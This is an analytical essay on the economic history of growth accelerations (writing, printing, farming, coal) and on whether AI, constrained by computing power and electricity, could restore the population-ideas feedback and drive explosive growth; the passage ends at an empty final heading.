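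In *Singularity, part 2*, published by the Foresight Institute, J. Storrs Hall argues that each jump in growth has two stages, an advance in handling information and, long after it, the physical changes it makes possible. Writing and its forerunners preceded farming, printing and science preceded industry, and computers and the internet will precede the next jump. If he is right, growth can fail to jump soon after an advance like writing or printing even though knowledge drives growth. He also assumes that each speed-up is about a quarter of the last. Farming sped growth up 250-fold and industry 60-fold, so the next factor would be about 15, which would cut a doubling time of 15 years to one. Computing has doubled at roughly that pace, and Hall, who calls part of this reasoning "a shot in the dark", expects the world economy to match it in the 2020s, 2030s or 2040s.

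Printing is his best case. Conversable Economist's *What Did Gutenberg's Printing Press Actually Change?* (2019) discusses the work of Jeremiah Dittmar and Skipper Seabold, who argue that printing pushed Europe towards the scientific revolution, partly by bringing new competition into European society. Science then had time to affect industry. But China printed from woodblocks long before Gutenberg, and no industrial revolution followed there. Benati and colleagues mention that the Chinese state used printing to build a large bureaucracy under the Tang and Northern Song dynasties.

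Writing fits Hall's sequence badly because people farmed for thousands of years before writing appeared in Uruk. Hall avoids this problem by counting cave pictures and tally marks as writing, since foragers were making them tens of thousands of years before farming. But with delays of 300 to 30,000 years between invention and jump, one could credit almost any jump to almost any invention. Hanson, who is also interested in jumps, gives writing little credit for either one. No jump has followed the telegraph in 160 years, so Hall leaves it out of his sequence.

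Jones reads the record differently. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, from before Edison's electric light until after the smartphone. He suggests that growth would have slowed without a succession of great inventions, because new ideas keep getting harder to find and each invention eventually runs out of uses. In his account, growth stayed steady because electricity took over from steam, and semiconductors from electricity.

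A steady growth rate could be the sum of many one-time increases in the level of income. Suppose an invention raises income by 20% over twenty years and has no further effect. It adds about 0.9 percentage points to yearly growth while it spreads, and then the boost ends. If a new invention of this kind arrives every ten years, two are always spreading at once, and growth stays at about 1.8% a year for as long as they keep arriving.

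We can't test whether American growth would have fallen without electricity. Growth did slow after 2004, when the extra boost from computers ran out, which is the kind of slowdown we would expect if Jones's reading is right. Syverson counts several accelerations linked to earlier general-purpose technologies, each raising annual growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two. Plotted over a long enough period, growth with these accelerations could plausibly look like a straight line.

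The steadiness of growth is harder to explain. It would be quite a coincidence if great inventions had arrived for 150 years at exactly the rate needed to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Jones's wider theory of growth offers another explanation. The number of people looking for ideas kept rising, in which case the great inventions didn't have to sustain growth on their own. His reading also explains little about writing or printing, since in 1450 there was no steady rise in income for Gutenberg's press to sustain.

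If Jones is right about the past, AI could be as important as electricity and American growth could still be 2% a year. He calls this the pessimistic view and doesn't hold it very firmly. He finds it more persuasive that AI will change things profoundly over the next 25 years.

### Whether AI is the fifth item on the list

Clay tablets, books and telegraph cables store or move what somebody already knows. An ordinary computer program works out new answers, but only by following rules that a programmer wrote. In all these cases, one person had to discover something worth recording, and another had to read it, understand it and act on it. Printers could produce many more books, but this did not give people more time to read them.

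AI removes at least one of these limits. In the speech *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2026) notes that AI models learn from examples, so they can pick up tasks whose rules nobody knows how to write down. He adds that AI may become an "invention in the method of invention", one that makes research itself more productive, but he says the same of personal computers. Jones observes, in the article that Conversable Economist quotes, that many inventions of the past 150 years automated some research work. Growth still stayed at 2%. Helping researchers is evidently not enough to set AI apart, so the case that AI is different has to rest on it doing much more of the research itself.

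AI already solves research problems in some fields. In late 2024 Jones gave one of OpenAI's models a problem in growth theory that had taken him a couple of hours at the whiteboard, and it produced the right answer in five minutes. He thinks he was lucky, since the model made mistakes on other problems. Two years later Claude supplied much of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Writing, printing and the telegraph could only record or transmit proofs that people had found, and older computer programs mostly carried out steps that mathematicians had already worked out.

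People still decide much of what computers work on. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix very quickly while a person decides which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. The Riemann proof fits that example only in part, because Alpöge left far more of the thinking to the machine. In the past, people found knowledge and machines handled it. That division has broken down for well-defined problems whose answers a computer can check, but it holds up better where someone must first decide what is worth asking.

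AI can apply knowledge as well as find it. A manual about databases can't update a database, but Barr reports that AI tools halved the time the Federal Reserve needed to update hundreds of them. AI is also much easier to start using than writing was, because people can give it instructions in everyday language. Barr cites an estimate that workers took up generative AI after late 2022 about as fast as they did computers after 1984.

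Most firms had not got far with AI by the end of 2025, though. That December, 17% of American businesses in a Census Bureau survey used it. In a McKinsey survey of mostly large companies, 88% did, but most of those were still experimenting or running pilots. Someone has to decide where AI can be trusted, check its output and reorganize the firm around it. This part of applying knowledge looks much as it did with electricity and computers.

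Productivity figures don't yet distinguish AI from earlier technologies either. American output per hour has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5% in the 2010s. Syverson doubts that AI started the rise, because it began when investment in AI was still small, though AI may be contributing now. He also found that productivity growth tended to pick up more in industries that used more AI, but the link is weak and could be due to chance. Retail is an exception, with little AI use and a large improvement. Even if AI had caused the whole rise, it would only have returned growth to its average since 1889, well below the rate computers produced between 1995 and 2004.

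## Land and energy

On a more physical view of economic history, growth sped up when people gained access to much more food and fuel. Farming let them get more food from the same land, and coal let them produce heat and power without relying on what the land could grow. People still had to learn how to plant and mine, but on this view knowledge mattered mainly because it gave them access to these inputs, which would explain why writing and printing did so little for growth on their own. AI opens up no new land or fuel, and it uses a lot of electricity. If the physical view is right, the comparison between AI and farming or industry is weak.

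### Food, storage and settled life

People can't eat most of what grows wild. Farmers clear it and grow plants that people can eat, so the same land feeds many more of them. Because farmers stay in one place, mothers don't have to carry small children from camp to camp and can have them closer together. Families can also own things too heavy to move, such as a granary, an oven or a walled field, which gives them a reason to build up capital.

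It is harder to say why foragers started farming, or why at least seven unconnected groups did so at roughly the same time. Matranga (2024), in *The Ant and the Grasshopper*, traces this to the seasons. Around the end of the last ice age, slow changes in Earth's orbit gave northern lands hotter summers and colder winters. Foragers usually deal with a lean month by walking to a place with more food, but that doesn't work when everywhere within reach is lean at the same time. It then makes more sense to store a surplus from the good season and stay near it. People who live beside their stored grain all year are well placed to notice that spilled seed comes up, and they have a good reason to plant some.

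Matranga compared climate data from around the world with the dates at which farming appeared. People in places with stronger seasons were more likely to invent farming, and their neighbours adopted it faster. Farming was invented only about seven times, which is a small sample, so the evidence on how fast neighbours adopted it is useful. The explanation also fits a steadier climate after the ice age, since a climate can vary less from century to century while its summers and winters grow further apart.

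If Matranga is right, changes in Earth's orbit triggered farming, and those changes didn't depend on how much foragers produced. That is a problem for Hanson's way of dating the next transition, which counts doublings of the economy.

Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, compared population density and income across countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. They could not observe technology that old directly, so they used the date farming began in each country as a stand-in, reasoning that a longer history of farming left people with better techniques. Because crowding might itself have pushed people into farming, they also used the number of local wild plants and animals suitable for domestication, which no prehistoric society could choose. Countries where farming began earlier or land was more productive had denser populations, but they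 were not detectably richer.

That is how a Malthusian economy should behave. The finding about density is firmer than the one about income. Income estimates for the period are uncertain and cover only about thirty countries, so failing to detect a difference in income is weak evidence that there was none.

A single rise in food per hectare raises output without permanently raising its growth rate. For the farming economy to keep doubling every 900 years or so, people had to keep improving their crops and clearing more forest. The first move from gathering to planting can't account for all of that growth.

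### The limit that coal removed

The historian E. A. Wrigley called the farming economy an organic economy, one whose food, heat and motive power come almost wholly from plants and animals, and so from land. The energy originally comes from the sun, according to Campop (2024), a website by population historians at Cambridge. Plants capture a small fraction of sunlight each year, people and horses eat some of the plants, and people burn wood for heat. In Tudor England, the muscles of people and draught animals provided roughly half of all the energy used, according to Wrigley's summary for VoxEU.

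In such an economy, food, cloth and fuel all compete for the same land. Raising more sheep leaves less land for wheat, and making more charcoal for iron leaves less for both. The economy can grow for a while, but each extra ton of iron or bale of cloth requires land that is poorer or needed for something else, so costs rise and output per head eventually falls. Adam Smith and other early economists expected growth to eventually stop, largely for this reason, and they had a good case for the economy they lived in.

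Coal got round the limit because it is a stock, formed from plants that grew over millions of years. Miners could therefore dig up far more energy in a year than British fields and forests could capture in the same time. An acre of managed woodland grows about as much heat in a year as a ton of coal contains. Replacing the coal that Britain burned in 1800 would have taken 15 million acres of woodland, according to Times Higher Education's *Britons who saw coal fuel nation's rise and rise*, which reviews Wrigley's work. That is more than a quarter of Great Britain, and people would have had to tend and fell all of it. By the mid-nineteenth century, charcoal for the iron industry alone would have required covering the whole country in trees, as Wrigley writes in a passage quoted in Knowledge Problem's *The Industrial Revolution Required More Energy Resources*.

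According to Wrigley's *The Path to Sustained Growth* (2016), English coal output in the mid-nineteenth century was 270 times what it had been in the 1560s. Population grew about five-and-a-half-fold over the same period, so coal output per head rose nearly fiftyfold. Total energy use per head rose only about fivefold, because coal had started out as a minor fuel.

Coal use grew too evenly to be a good explanation for the sudden start of the industrial revolution. Coal already supplied half of England's energy at the start of the eighteenth century, decades before the famous inventions, and well over 90% by the middle of the nineteenth. In a passage quoted by the economics blog himaginary (2011), Wrigley notes that coal use per head grew at a remarkably even pace for three centuries, doubling about every fifty years.

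Wrigley's main claim is easier to defend. He thinks coal explains why British growth continued, when earlier bursts of growth had ended once land ran short. Italy at its unification in 1861 still used energy much as Tudor England had, and he argues that no country could escape the limit set by land without fossil fuel. Coal reserves can run out, though, and Campop mentions that Britons briefly argued in the 1860s over whether theirs were about to.

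### Wages and the price of coal

The price of energy may also have mattered. According to the economic historian Robert Allen, in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective*, labour in eighteenth-century Britain was remarkably expensive and energy remarkably cheap. The steam engine, the new spinning machines and the coke-fired blast furnace all used more coal or capital and less labour. Allen argues that people invented and adopted them in Britain because that was where they were profitable.

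Suppose a machine saves ten days of labour and burns a ton of coal each week. Where a day's work costs a shilling and a ton of coal costs five, the machine saves its owner five shillings a week. Where a day's work costs half a shilling and a ton of coal costs ten, the same machine loses five shillings a week. A manufacturer there would be sensible to ignore the machine and would have no reason to spend years inventing one.

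Newcomen's engine wasted fuel, but it survived partly because many of the early engines pumped water out of coal mines, where fuel cost next to nothing. British engineers then spent decades reducing how much coal the engines burned, until they were profitable even in countries with expensive fuel, and foreign firms adopted the improved engines. In *Why the industrial revolution was British* (2011), Allen adds that high wages let British workers afford schooling and training, which increased the number of people able to invent things.

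A weakness of Allen's theory is that high wages alone don't explain why inventors concentrated on saving labour, since a manufacturer gains by cutting any cost. The theory also requires that labour-saving inventions were more promising than others, which is hard to know because it means judging inventions nobody made.

Evidence from inside England also counts against him. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023), in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, compared how English counties grew between the 1760s and the 1830s. Industry grew in counties that began with low wages and many skilled mechanics. Being close to coal explained little, as did literacy and banks. Their earlier paper *Roots of the Industrial Revolution* (2015) presents this as an argument against high wages and cheap coal as explanations.

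Both sides could still be partly right, because Allen compares Britain with the Continent and Asia, while Kelly and his co-authors compare English counties with one another. Wages in a poor northern county might have been low for England but high for Europe. If so, the county figures don't refute Allen's comparison between countries, but they make it harder to believe that manufacturers were responding to high wages, since they set up where English wages were lowest.

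*The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (2020), an earlier version of the same work, gives coal an indirect role. Coal hardly mattered in powering the first textile machines, but for centuries it had given British metalworkers cheap heat. Their trades trained the toolmakers, founders and watchmakers who later built the machines. If that is right, a county could benefit from coal without having its own, if it had the craftsmen.

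### How much coal mattered

Clark and Jacks (2007), in *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1700–1869*, come close to saying that coal didn't matter. They gathered prices for coal at the mine and in the market, prices for firewood, and coal rents, which miners paid landowners for the right to dig.

Coal output rose enormously without a matching rise in the price at the mine. Miners may have learned to reach deep seams cheaply just as the shallow ones ran out, in which case the industrial revolution depended on better mining. Or deep coal may never have been very expensive to dig, and output rose because customers wanted more. Rents help to distinguish the two explanations. If deep coal had been expensive before mining improved, owners of shallow coal could have charged high rents, but rents were low. Clark and Jacks conclude that demand explains most of the rise in output, and that having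 coal in the ground contributed a negligible amount to British incomes.

A low rent shows that one more ton of coal was easy to get, not what would have happened with no coal at all, just as a low water bill doesn't show that a city could do without water. Clark and Jacks also tried to work out how Britain would have managed without its own coal, or without any coal in Europe. Economics Observatory's *What can we learn from the role of coal* describes the results as speculative. Firewood prices are of limited help because they reflect the cost of supplying a market town, and each cartload would have cost far more if Britain had needed the yearly growth of 15 million acres.

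The growth of European cities near coalfields suggests that coal mattered more than skeptics claim. In *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution*, Fernihough and O'Rourke (2021) tracked the sizes of European cities from 1300 to 1900. Cities near coalfields grew no faster than others before 1750, but substantially faster afterward. Because people might have looked harder for coal near cities that were already doing well, the study also used distance to rocks from the Carboniferous period, when most European coal formed. City growth could not have affected the location of these rocks, which formed some 300 million years ago, and the result held. An earlier version of the paper attributed around 60% of the growth of European cities between 1750 and 1900 to coal.

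That figure has the same weakness as Dittmar's estimate for printing, because it concerns where growth happened. Coal was heavy and expensive to move overland, so it made sense to build factories that needed it near mines. Without coal, some of the same people might have worked in other cities. The period also runs to 1900, so it includes the railways and the widespread use of steam power, which makes the figure better evidence of how industry spread than of how it began.

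*Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004) estimated steam's contribution to economic growth with the method economists use for computers, which weights growth in the number and quality of machines by the machines' share of the economy's costs. A technology that improves quickly but accounts for a tiny share of costs can therefore add only a little to growth. By this measure, steam contributed little before 1830. Its effect peaked about a hundred years after James Watt's 1769 improvement to the engine, once engines could run at high pressure, and even then it added less to yearly growth than computers later did.

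By the usual estimates, British output grew by about 0.7% a year between 1700 and 1760 and by 1.9% a year between 1801 and 1831. Many factories still ran on water wheels at the time, so steam power can't have caused this first acceleration. But most of the extra output went to a rapidly growing population, which an organic economy should have struggled to support.

However, Soft Machines' *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels* reports that only about a tenth of English coal went into steam engines by 1800. Most of the industrial demand was for heat, to make products such as bricks and glass. Coal could therefore have supported British industry long before steam engines were widely used. Crafts's figures can't rule this out because they measure steam engines, and the county comparison is also weak evidence against it if cheap heat benefited the whole country through its metal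 trades.

A model of energy and growth can make sense of much of this disagreement. Stern and Kander (2011), in *The Role of Energy in the Industrial Revolution and Modern Economic Growth*, took the standard growth model and added energy as an input that capital and labour can replace only with difficulty. Economists call inputs complements when plenty of one doesn't make up for a lack of the other, and substitutes when it does. A simple formula of the same general kind is

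Y = 2XE / (X + E)

Here Y is output, X is capital and labour combined, and E is energy. Suppose X is 100 and E is 1, as in a country with plenty of workers and hardly any fuel. Output is then 1.98. Doubling capital and labour raises it only to 1.99, while doubling energy raises it to 3.92. If X is instead 1 and E is 100, doubling energy barely raises output, while doubling capital and labour nearly doubles it.

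Stern and Kander fitted their model to two centuries of Swedish data and found that energy and the other inputs were complements. The model economy gets stuck in a Malthusian state when energy is scarce, but with abundant energy it behaves like the modern economies in textbooks, where energy hardly appears. Growing energy supplies explained much of Sweden's economic growth before about 1950, and better technology explained more of it afterwards.

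Energy may have held back every country in 1700 even if it looks unimportant in a rich country today. But Sweden industrialized later than Britain and under different conditions, and the model doesn't explain why growth began in one place and not another. Coal probably removed a limit that would have stopped British growth within a few generations, but the evidence that it started that growth is much weaker. Britain had burned large amounts of coal long before 1760, and mechanical skill is a better predictor than coal of which English counties industrialized.

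### What AI takes from the grid

AI makes no comparable addition to the world's energy. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, they will use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) gives a similar figure of roughly 1,000 if governments keep to their stated policies. These totals include all data centres, not only those built mainly for AI, whose electricity use grew by 50% in 2025.

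Three per cent is small for a technology that might transform the world economy, but the demand is concentrated in a few places. Data centres accounted for around half of the rise in electricity use in the United States in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*.

The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* quotes the agency's head, Fatih Birol, as saying that AI is "still an energy taker" but is becoming "an energy maker" too. He is referring to technology companies' investment in new kinds of power. By the spring of 2026, data-centre operators had conditional agreements to buy electricity from 45 gigawatts of small nuclear reactors, up from 25 at the end of 2024. If all of those reactors were built and ran continuously, they would produce about 390 terawatt-hours a year, which is less than data centres already use.

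AI could do more by saving energy. The IEA estimates that known uses of AI, such as running factories more efficiently, could save 13 exajoules a year by 2035 if firms adopted them widely. That is about 3,600 terawatt-hours, or nearly four times what data centres are expected to use in 2030. But it is only 3% of the energy the world's consumers use, whereas coal gave England five times as much energy per head.

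The first steam engines drained coal mines, burning some coal but giving miners access to much more. To match that, AI would have to help engineers build power stations far faster or make fusion practical. It might, given how quickly it is progressing on research problems, but so far AI has affected the energy supply mainly through the money its customers spend.

### Computing power as the new land

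Land limited the number of people in a farming economy because each person had to eat. Computing power limits the number of AI workers in much the same way, because every working copy of a model needs chips to run on. The number of copies that companies can run at once, W, is:

W = C / c

C is the total computing power available for running models, and c is the amount each worker needs. Chip makers raise C by producing more and better chips, much as farmers cleared new land. Engineers lower c by making models more efficient, much as a better strain of wheat let one field feed more people.

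AI's energy efficiency has improved much faster than any crop's yield. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. But people have also started giving AI more demanding tasks, such as making a video or completing a long piece of work as an agent, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as answering a simple question. If computing power doubles and each task needs a tenth as much of it, companies can run twenty times as many tasks. If the new tasks also need a hundred times as much computing power as the old ones at the same efficiency, companies can run only a fifth as many tasks as they did originally.

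Unlike spare food in a Malthusian economy, which led to more people without anyone planning it, spare computing power leads to more AI workers only if somebody finds them worth paying for. For now, this condition hardly slows the growth of AI. Five technology companies made over $400 billion in capital investments in 2025, more than the world invested in producing oil and gas, and the IEA expected their spending to rise by another 75% in 2026.

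China is a good test of whether energy or chips limit AI development, because it has plenty of energy but not enough chips. Yew and Wen (2026) report in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* that China's huge expansion of power generation might help it narrow the gap with the United States. One project has a pair of wind turbines as tall as a 73-storey building, floating 70 kilometres off the southern coast.

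So far the electricity hasn't been enough. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI studied one of China's largest AI data centres, which belongs to the chip designer Huawei and is in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on the roofs in satellite images, worked out how much heat the units could remove, and from that estimated how many chips the buildings held. They put the site's computing power at about 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a yardstick. The method is rough, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, the SpaceX data centre in Tennessee that is the world's largest, has about 14 times as much computing power as their central estimate, so the gap is large even at the top of that range.

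American export controls are the main reason. Huawei's 910C chip has about three-quarters of the performance of Nvidia's H100, while Nvidia's newer chips have two and a half times the H100's performance. Huawei also makes fewer chips. Combining these two differences, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's total output of computing power is roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Cheap electricity can't make up for such a large shortage of chips.

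Costs support the same conclusion, because electricity is a small part of the total. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's working computers at 170 megawatts and their capital cost at $6.4 billion. At an assumed six cents per kilowatt-hour, a year's electricity would cost about $90 million, excluding cooling, compared with nearly $1.3 billion a year for capital costs spread over five years. Halving the price of electricity would therefore make AI workers only slightly cheaper. In Allen's account, by contrast, the price of coal could decide whether a machine was worth having.

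Companies in the United States, by contrast, can buy the best chips but may wait years for a grid connection. Some plan to burn gas on site instead, even though the IEA calculates that a reliable supply requires 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre needs. This electricity is expensive, but a delay would cost more because billions of dollars' worth of chips would sit idle. Gas turbines are also scarce, and the IEA expects a shortage of the fast memory used in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027.

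AI models need both chips and electricity to run, and neither can replace the other, so whichever is scarcer sets the limit. In China the limit is chips, while in America it is increasingly how quickly companies can get connected to power.

### If land or energy was the main driver

Taken literally, the physical account suggests that AI does not share the mechanism behind past accelerations. Farming gave people more food from the land and coal gave them far more energy, but AI needs more energy and supplies none. It would be like computers and the telegraph, which use existing supplies better and give the economy a boost that eventually ends.

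Stern and Kander's model suggests a less gloomy conclusion. If energy is abundant in today's rich countries, its supply no longer limits their growth, and AI could speed growth up without providing a new source of energy. The IEA's projections are consistent with this. It estimates that extra growth from AI would raise world energy demand in 2035 by only 1% to 4%, because most of that growth would come in services that use little energy. But the estimate assumes a fairly ordinary boost to productivity, so it is of little use for predicting energy demand in an economy that doubles every year or two and has to build factories and houses to match.

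A looser version of the physical account supports the comparison better. Farming relieved a shortage of wild food, and coal relieved a shortage of land. Perhaps AI will relieve a shortage of human labour by substituting chips and electricity for workers, as coal substituted for wood from forests. Income shares provide some support for this. When inputs are complements, the scarce one tends to take a large share of income, and in rich countries labour takes about two-thirds. Much of that pays for physical work, which AI can't do without robots, but a large part pays for thinking.

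Under the looser version, nearly any success can count as relief from some shortage, so it needs a stricter test. Coal suggests one. It relieved the shortage of land because miners could keep expanding output without steeply rising costs, as Clark and Jacks found. For AI to relieve a shortage in the same way, computing power would also have to keep expanding without steeply rising costs.

By that test AI is doing well so far. English coal output rose twentyfold between 1700 and the middle of the nineteenth century, doubling about every 35 years. Crawford cites an estimate that the computing power of Nvidia's chips was recently doubling every ten months. But much of that growth has come from better chips and spare capacity on the grid. If data centres doubled their electricity use every year after 2030, by 2035 they would need nearly as much as the whole world is expected to use in 2030. More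 efficient chips and models would delay that date. Without them, AI could keep growing at that speed only if it brought a new supply of energy with it, as coal did.

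## The feedback between population and ideas

Ideas such as better ploughs and pumps raised the output of food and fuel. This allowed more people to live, and a larger population found more ideas. Growth economists who take an AI-driven acceleration seriously usually start from this loop. It broke in the richest countries in the late nineteenth century, when families began to have fewer children even though they were getting richer. AI could restore it if output could buy machines that do people's work, including finding ideas.

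### Kremer's model

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, wrote the loop as a pair of equations. The first gives output in a farming economy with a fixed amount of land:

Y = A · L^α

Y is output, A is knowledge and L is the number of people. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, so each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Income per person is A / L^(1−α). In a Malthusian economy, population grows until this income is back at subsistence, which we can call m. Setting the two equal and solving for L gives the number of people the economy can support:

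L = (A/m)^(1/(1−α))

The second equation describes where knowledge comes from:

growth rate of A = g · L

Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, regardless of population size, and g measures how much one person adds to the growth rate of knowledge. Ideas are nonrival, so everyone can use every invention, and doubling the population doubles that growth rate. If α is one half, the exponent in the population formula is 2, so doubling knowledge quadruples the population, which quadruples the growth rate of knowledge.

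Population follows the same pattern, and its growth rate rises in proportion to its size. If one doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250, so infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years. This is called hyperbolic growth, and its formula reaches infinity at a finite date. In 1960 a group of electrical engineers fitted such a formula to world population and concluded, presumably as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, and the world population is a little over eight billion.

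Kremer tested the model on population estimates going back a million years. Population growth was about half a percentage point a year higher for each extra billion people, and it was roughly zero when population was near zero, as the model predicts. Growth rose from about 0.6% a year in 1800, when there were 900 million people, to 2% in 1960, when there were 3 billion.

The fit is much worse for early farming. With 5 million people in 5000 BC, Kremer's line gives growth of about 0.0026% a year, but his table shows 0.034%, thirteen times as much. The large modern numbers largely determine the line, so this error hardly affects it. The early figures are rough, but taken at face value they suggest that farming raised growth by more than population size alone can explain.

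Today's countries can't provide a clean test, because they share ideas. Belgium is rich mostly thanks to things that Belgians didn't invent. Kremer therefore looked at places that rising seas had cut off from one another about ten thousand years ago: Eurasia with Africa, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. By 1500, their levels of technology ranked in the same order as their starting populations. Chance alone would produce that order once in 120 times. But Tom Davidson points out in his report for Coefficient Giving that Eurasia also seems to have had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia, which might have been enough to put it ahead.

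Kremer also considered whether each idea could have made the next one easier, with population merely following the growth of knowledge. To match the long record, this effect would have to be so strong that the rough doubling of knowledge in the decades after the Second World War would by itself have made knowledge grow eight times as fast. Its growth did not speed up nearly that much, so he concluded that the number of people matters.

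### How much harder ideas get to find

Kremer's second equation is a special case of a more general one, the idea production function, which economists use to describe how research adds to knowledge:

Ȧ = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Ȧ is the amount of new knowledge per year, L is now the amount of research labour, and δ is how productive each researcher is. The philosopher Toby Ord explains the other two parameters in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). λ measures the returns to adding researchers. It is usually below 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts, or "step on toes". β measures how much harder ideas become to find as researchers "fish out" the easy ones. Kremer's simple model has λ equal to 1 and β equal to 0.

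Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of knowledge, δL^λ / A^β. If β is above zero, the denominator rises with every discovery, and a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. To keep growth steady, research labour has to keep growing, at a rate that depends on λ/β. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a review of the arguments by two researchers at Epoch AI, reports a 2020 estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that this ratio is about 0.32 for the American economy. At that value, productivity growth of 1% a year requires research labour to grow by about 3% a year.

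A loop between people and ideas can overcome this, but only under a condition. At subsistence, knowledge rises in step with L^(1−α). If a fixed share of people do research, the growth rate of knowledge is then proportional to L^(λ−β(1−α)). It rises with population only if

λ/β + α > 1

α is below 1 because land is limited, so the condition compares the shortage of land with the difficulty of finding ideas. Kremer takes one third as a generous estimate of land's importance in a farming economy, which makes α two thirds. The loop then speeds up only if λ/β is above one third, and the modern American estimate is slightly below that.

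That doesn't refute Kremer. He also considers a version with capital in which land's share is only a tenth, and ideas may have been easier to find before anyone had looked for them. He estimates λ/β at 2 from population growth in rich countries. Bloom and colleagues instead measured research effort, which grew far faster than population, so each unit of effort appears to have achieved less. Still, applying the loop to the farming era requires a land share below a third or returns to research above modern levels.

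### Richer families, fewer children

In the simple model, population adjusts to new ideas at once. In reality, raising children takes decades, and no population can grow by more than a few per cent a year. In the fuller version of Kremer's model, this limit eventually stops the acceleration. Knowledge grows faster and faster until population can't keep up, and income per person starts to rise. Higher income at first means more surviving children, but past a certain level parents have fewer, perhaps because higher wages make the time spent on children more expensive and because educating each child costs more. Rising incomes, which the feedback between population and ideas had helped to produce, therefore ended that feedback.

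Davidson dates the break in rich countries to about 1880. From then on, extra output made people richer and better educated but did not increase their number. Growth in income per person at the technological frontier stopped accelerating soon afterwards and has stayed near 2% a year.

It stayed there because research kept expanding by other means. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Davidson estimates that about 20 million people work in research and development. He guesses that the world's research effort is 1,000 times what it was two thousand years ago, because the population is thirty times larger and the share of people doing research is perhaps thirty times larger. That share can't rise forever, and population growth is slowing, so he expects economic growth to slow over this century unless there is a breakthrough in AI.

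According to Kremer's table, world population growth rose from 0.8% a year around 1900 to 2% in the 1960s, long after income growth in the richest countries had levelled off. Most of the extra births were in poor countries, where few people had the schooling or money to do research. So the production of ideas can't depend on the number of people alone, as it does in Kremer's second equation. It must depend on something closer to the number who are in a position to look for ideas.

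Davidson doubts another possible explanation, that growth stopped accelerating because ideas became much harder to find in the twentieth century. In several growth models Davidson checked, growth would have kept accelerating if population had continued to rise with output, even as ideas became harder to find. Without that population response, growth would have stopped accelerating even if ideas had been easier to find.

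### Workers that output can buy

Economists call an input accumulable if extra output can be turned into more of it. Capital is accumulable because people can save part of what they produce and use it to build machines. Labour used to be accumulable because extra output led to more births, and it would be again if machines could do everything a worker does.

Suppose an economy saves 25% of its output, produces 0.3 units of output a year for every unit of capital, and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year. Its capital then grows at

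0.25 × 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.025, or 2.5% a year

In an ordinary economy, saving alone can't sustain this growth. If the exponent on capital is 0.3, doubling the number of machines but not the number of workers raises output by only about 23%. Each unit of capital then produces about 0.18 units of output instead of 0.3, and saving no longer replaces the capital that wears out. But if the capital includes machines that do all the work of people, doubling it doubles output. Each unit of capital still produces 0.3 units of output, and growth of 2.5% can continue with no new workers and no new ideas.

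Now suppose that new ideas double productivity, so that each unit of capital produces 0.6:

0.25 × 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.10, or 10% a year

In today's economy, a single doubling of productivity would raise output enormously but speed up growth only temporarily. In this example, full automation alone gives growth of only 2.5%, and doubling productivity permanently quadruples that rate because each machine produces more output to invest in new machines. New investment doubles from 7.5% to 15% of capital, while wear stays at 5%. The match with the quadrupling in Kremer's example is a coincidence. Growth passes 30% only if productivity rises almost fivefold.

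The literature usually defines explosive growth as growth in the world economy of at least 30% a year, which would double its size every two to three years. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, chose this threshold because it is ten times the recent rate. He argues that AI workers would restore the old feedback between population and ideas by taking the place of extra people.

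Erdil and Besiroglu set the same bar and work out when the loop would speed up. Their condition is

r + d > 1

where r is λ/β, and d is the percentage by which output rises when all the inputs that money can buy rise by 1%. This is the condition for the farming economy, with machines in the place of people. In the farming economy, d is below 1 because nobody can make more land. In an AI economy, d is below 1 to the extent that output depends on sites, energy or anything else that investment can't quickly expand. With r at 0.32, d has to be above 0.68. An AI economy could therefore depend on such fixed inputs about as much as Kremer's farmers depended on land and still, just barely, accelerate.

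They also calculate how fast the workforce could grow if AI found no new ideas. They take an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 calculations a second and assume that an AI could do a person's work with the same computing power. At the chip prices of the time, such a worker would cost about $15,000. An economy that saved 20% of its output could then grow by more than 30% a year just by buying more of them.

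This second calculation is fragile. It treats wear as negligible, although chips last only a few years. If 30% of capital wore out each year, the economy would have to save about 40% of its income, which some East Asian countries have managed. If matching the brain takes ten times as much computing, no possible saving rate is high enough. But the price of computing was halving about every two and a half years, which would make up a tenfold difference in a little over eight years. The calculation also leaves out robots, and industrial ones for jobs such as welding cost around $100,000 each.

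### How likely, and what has changed since

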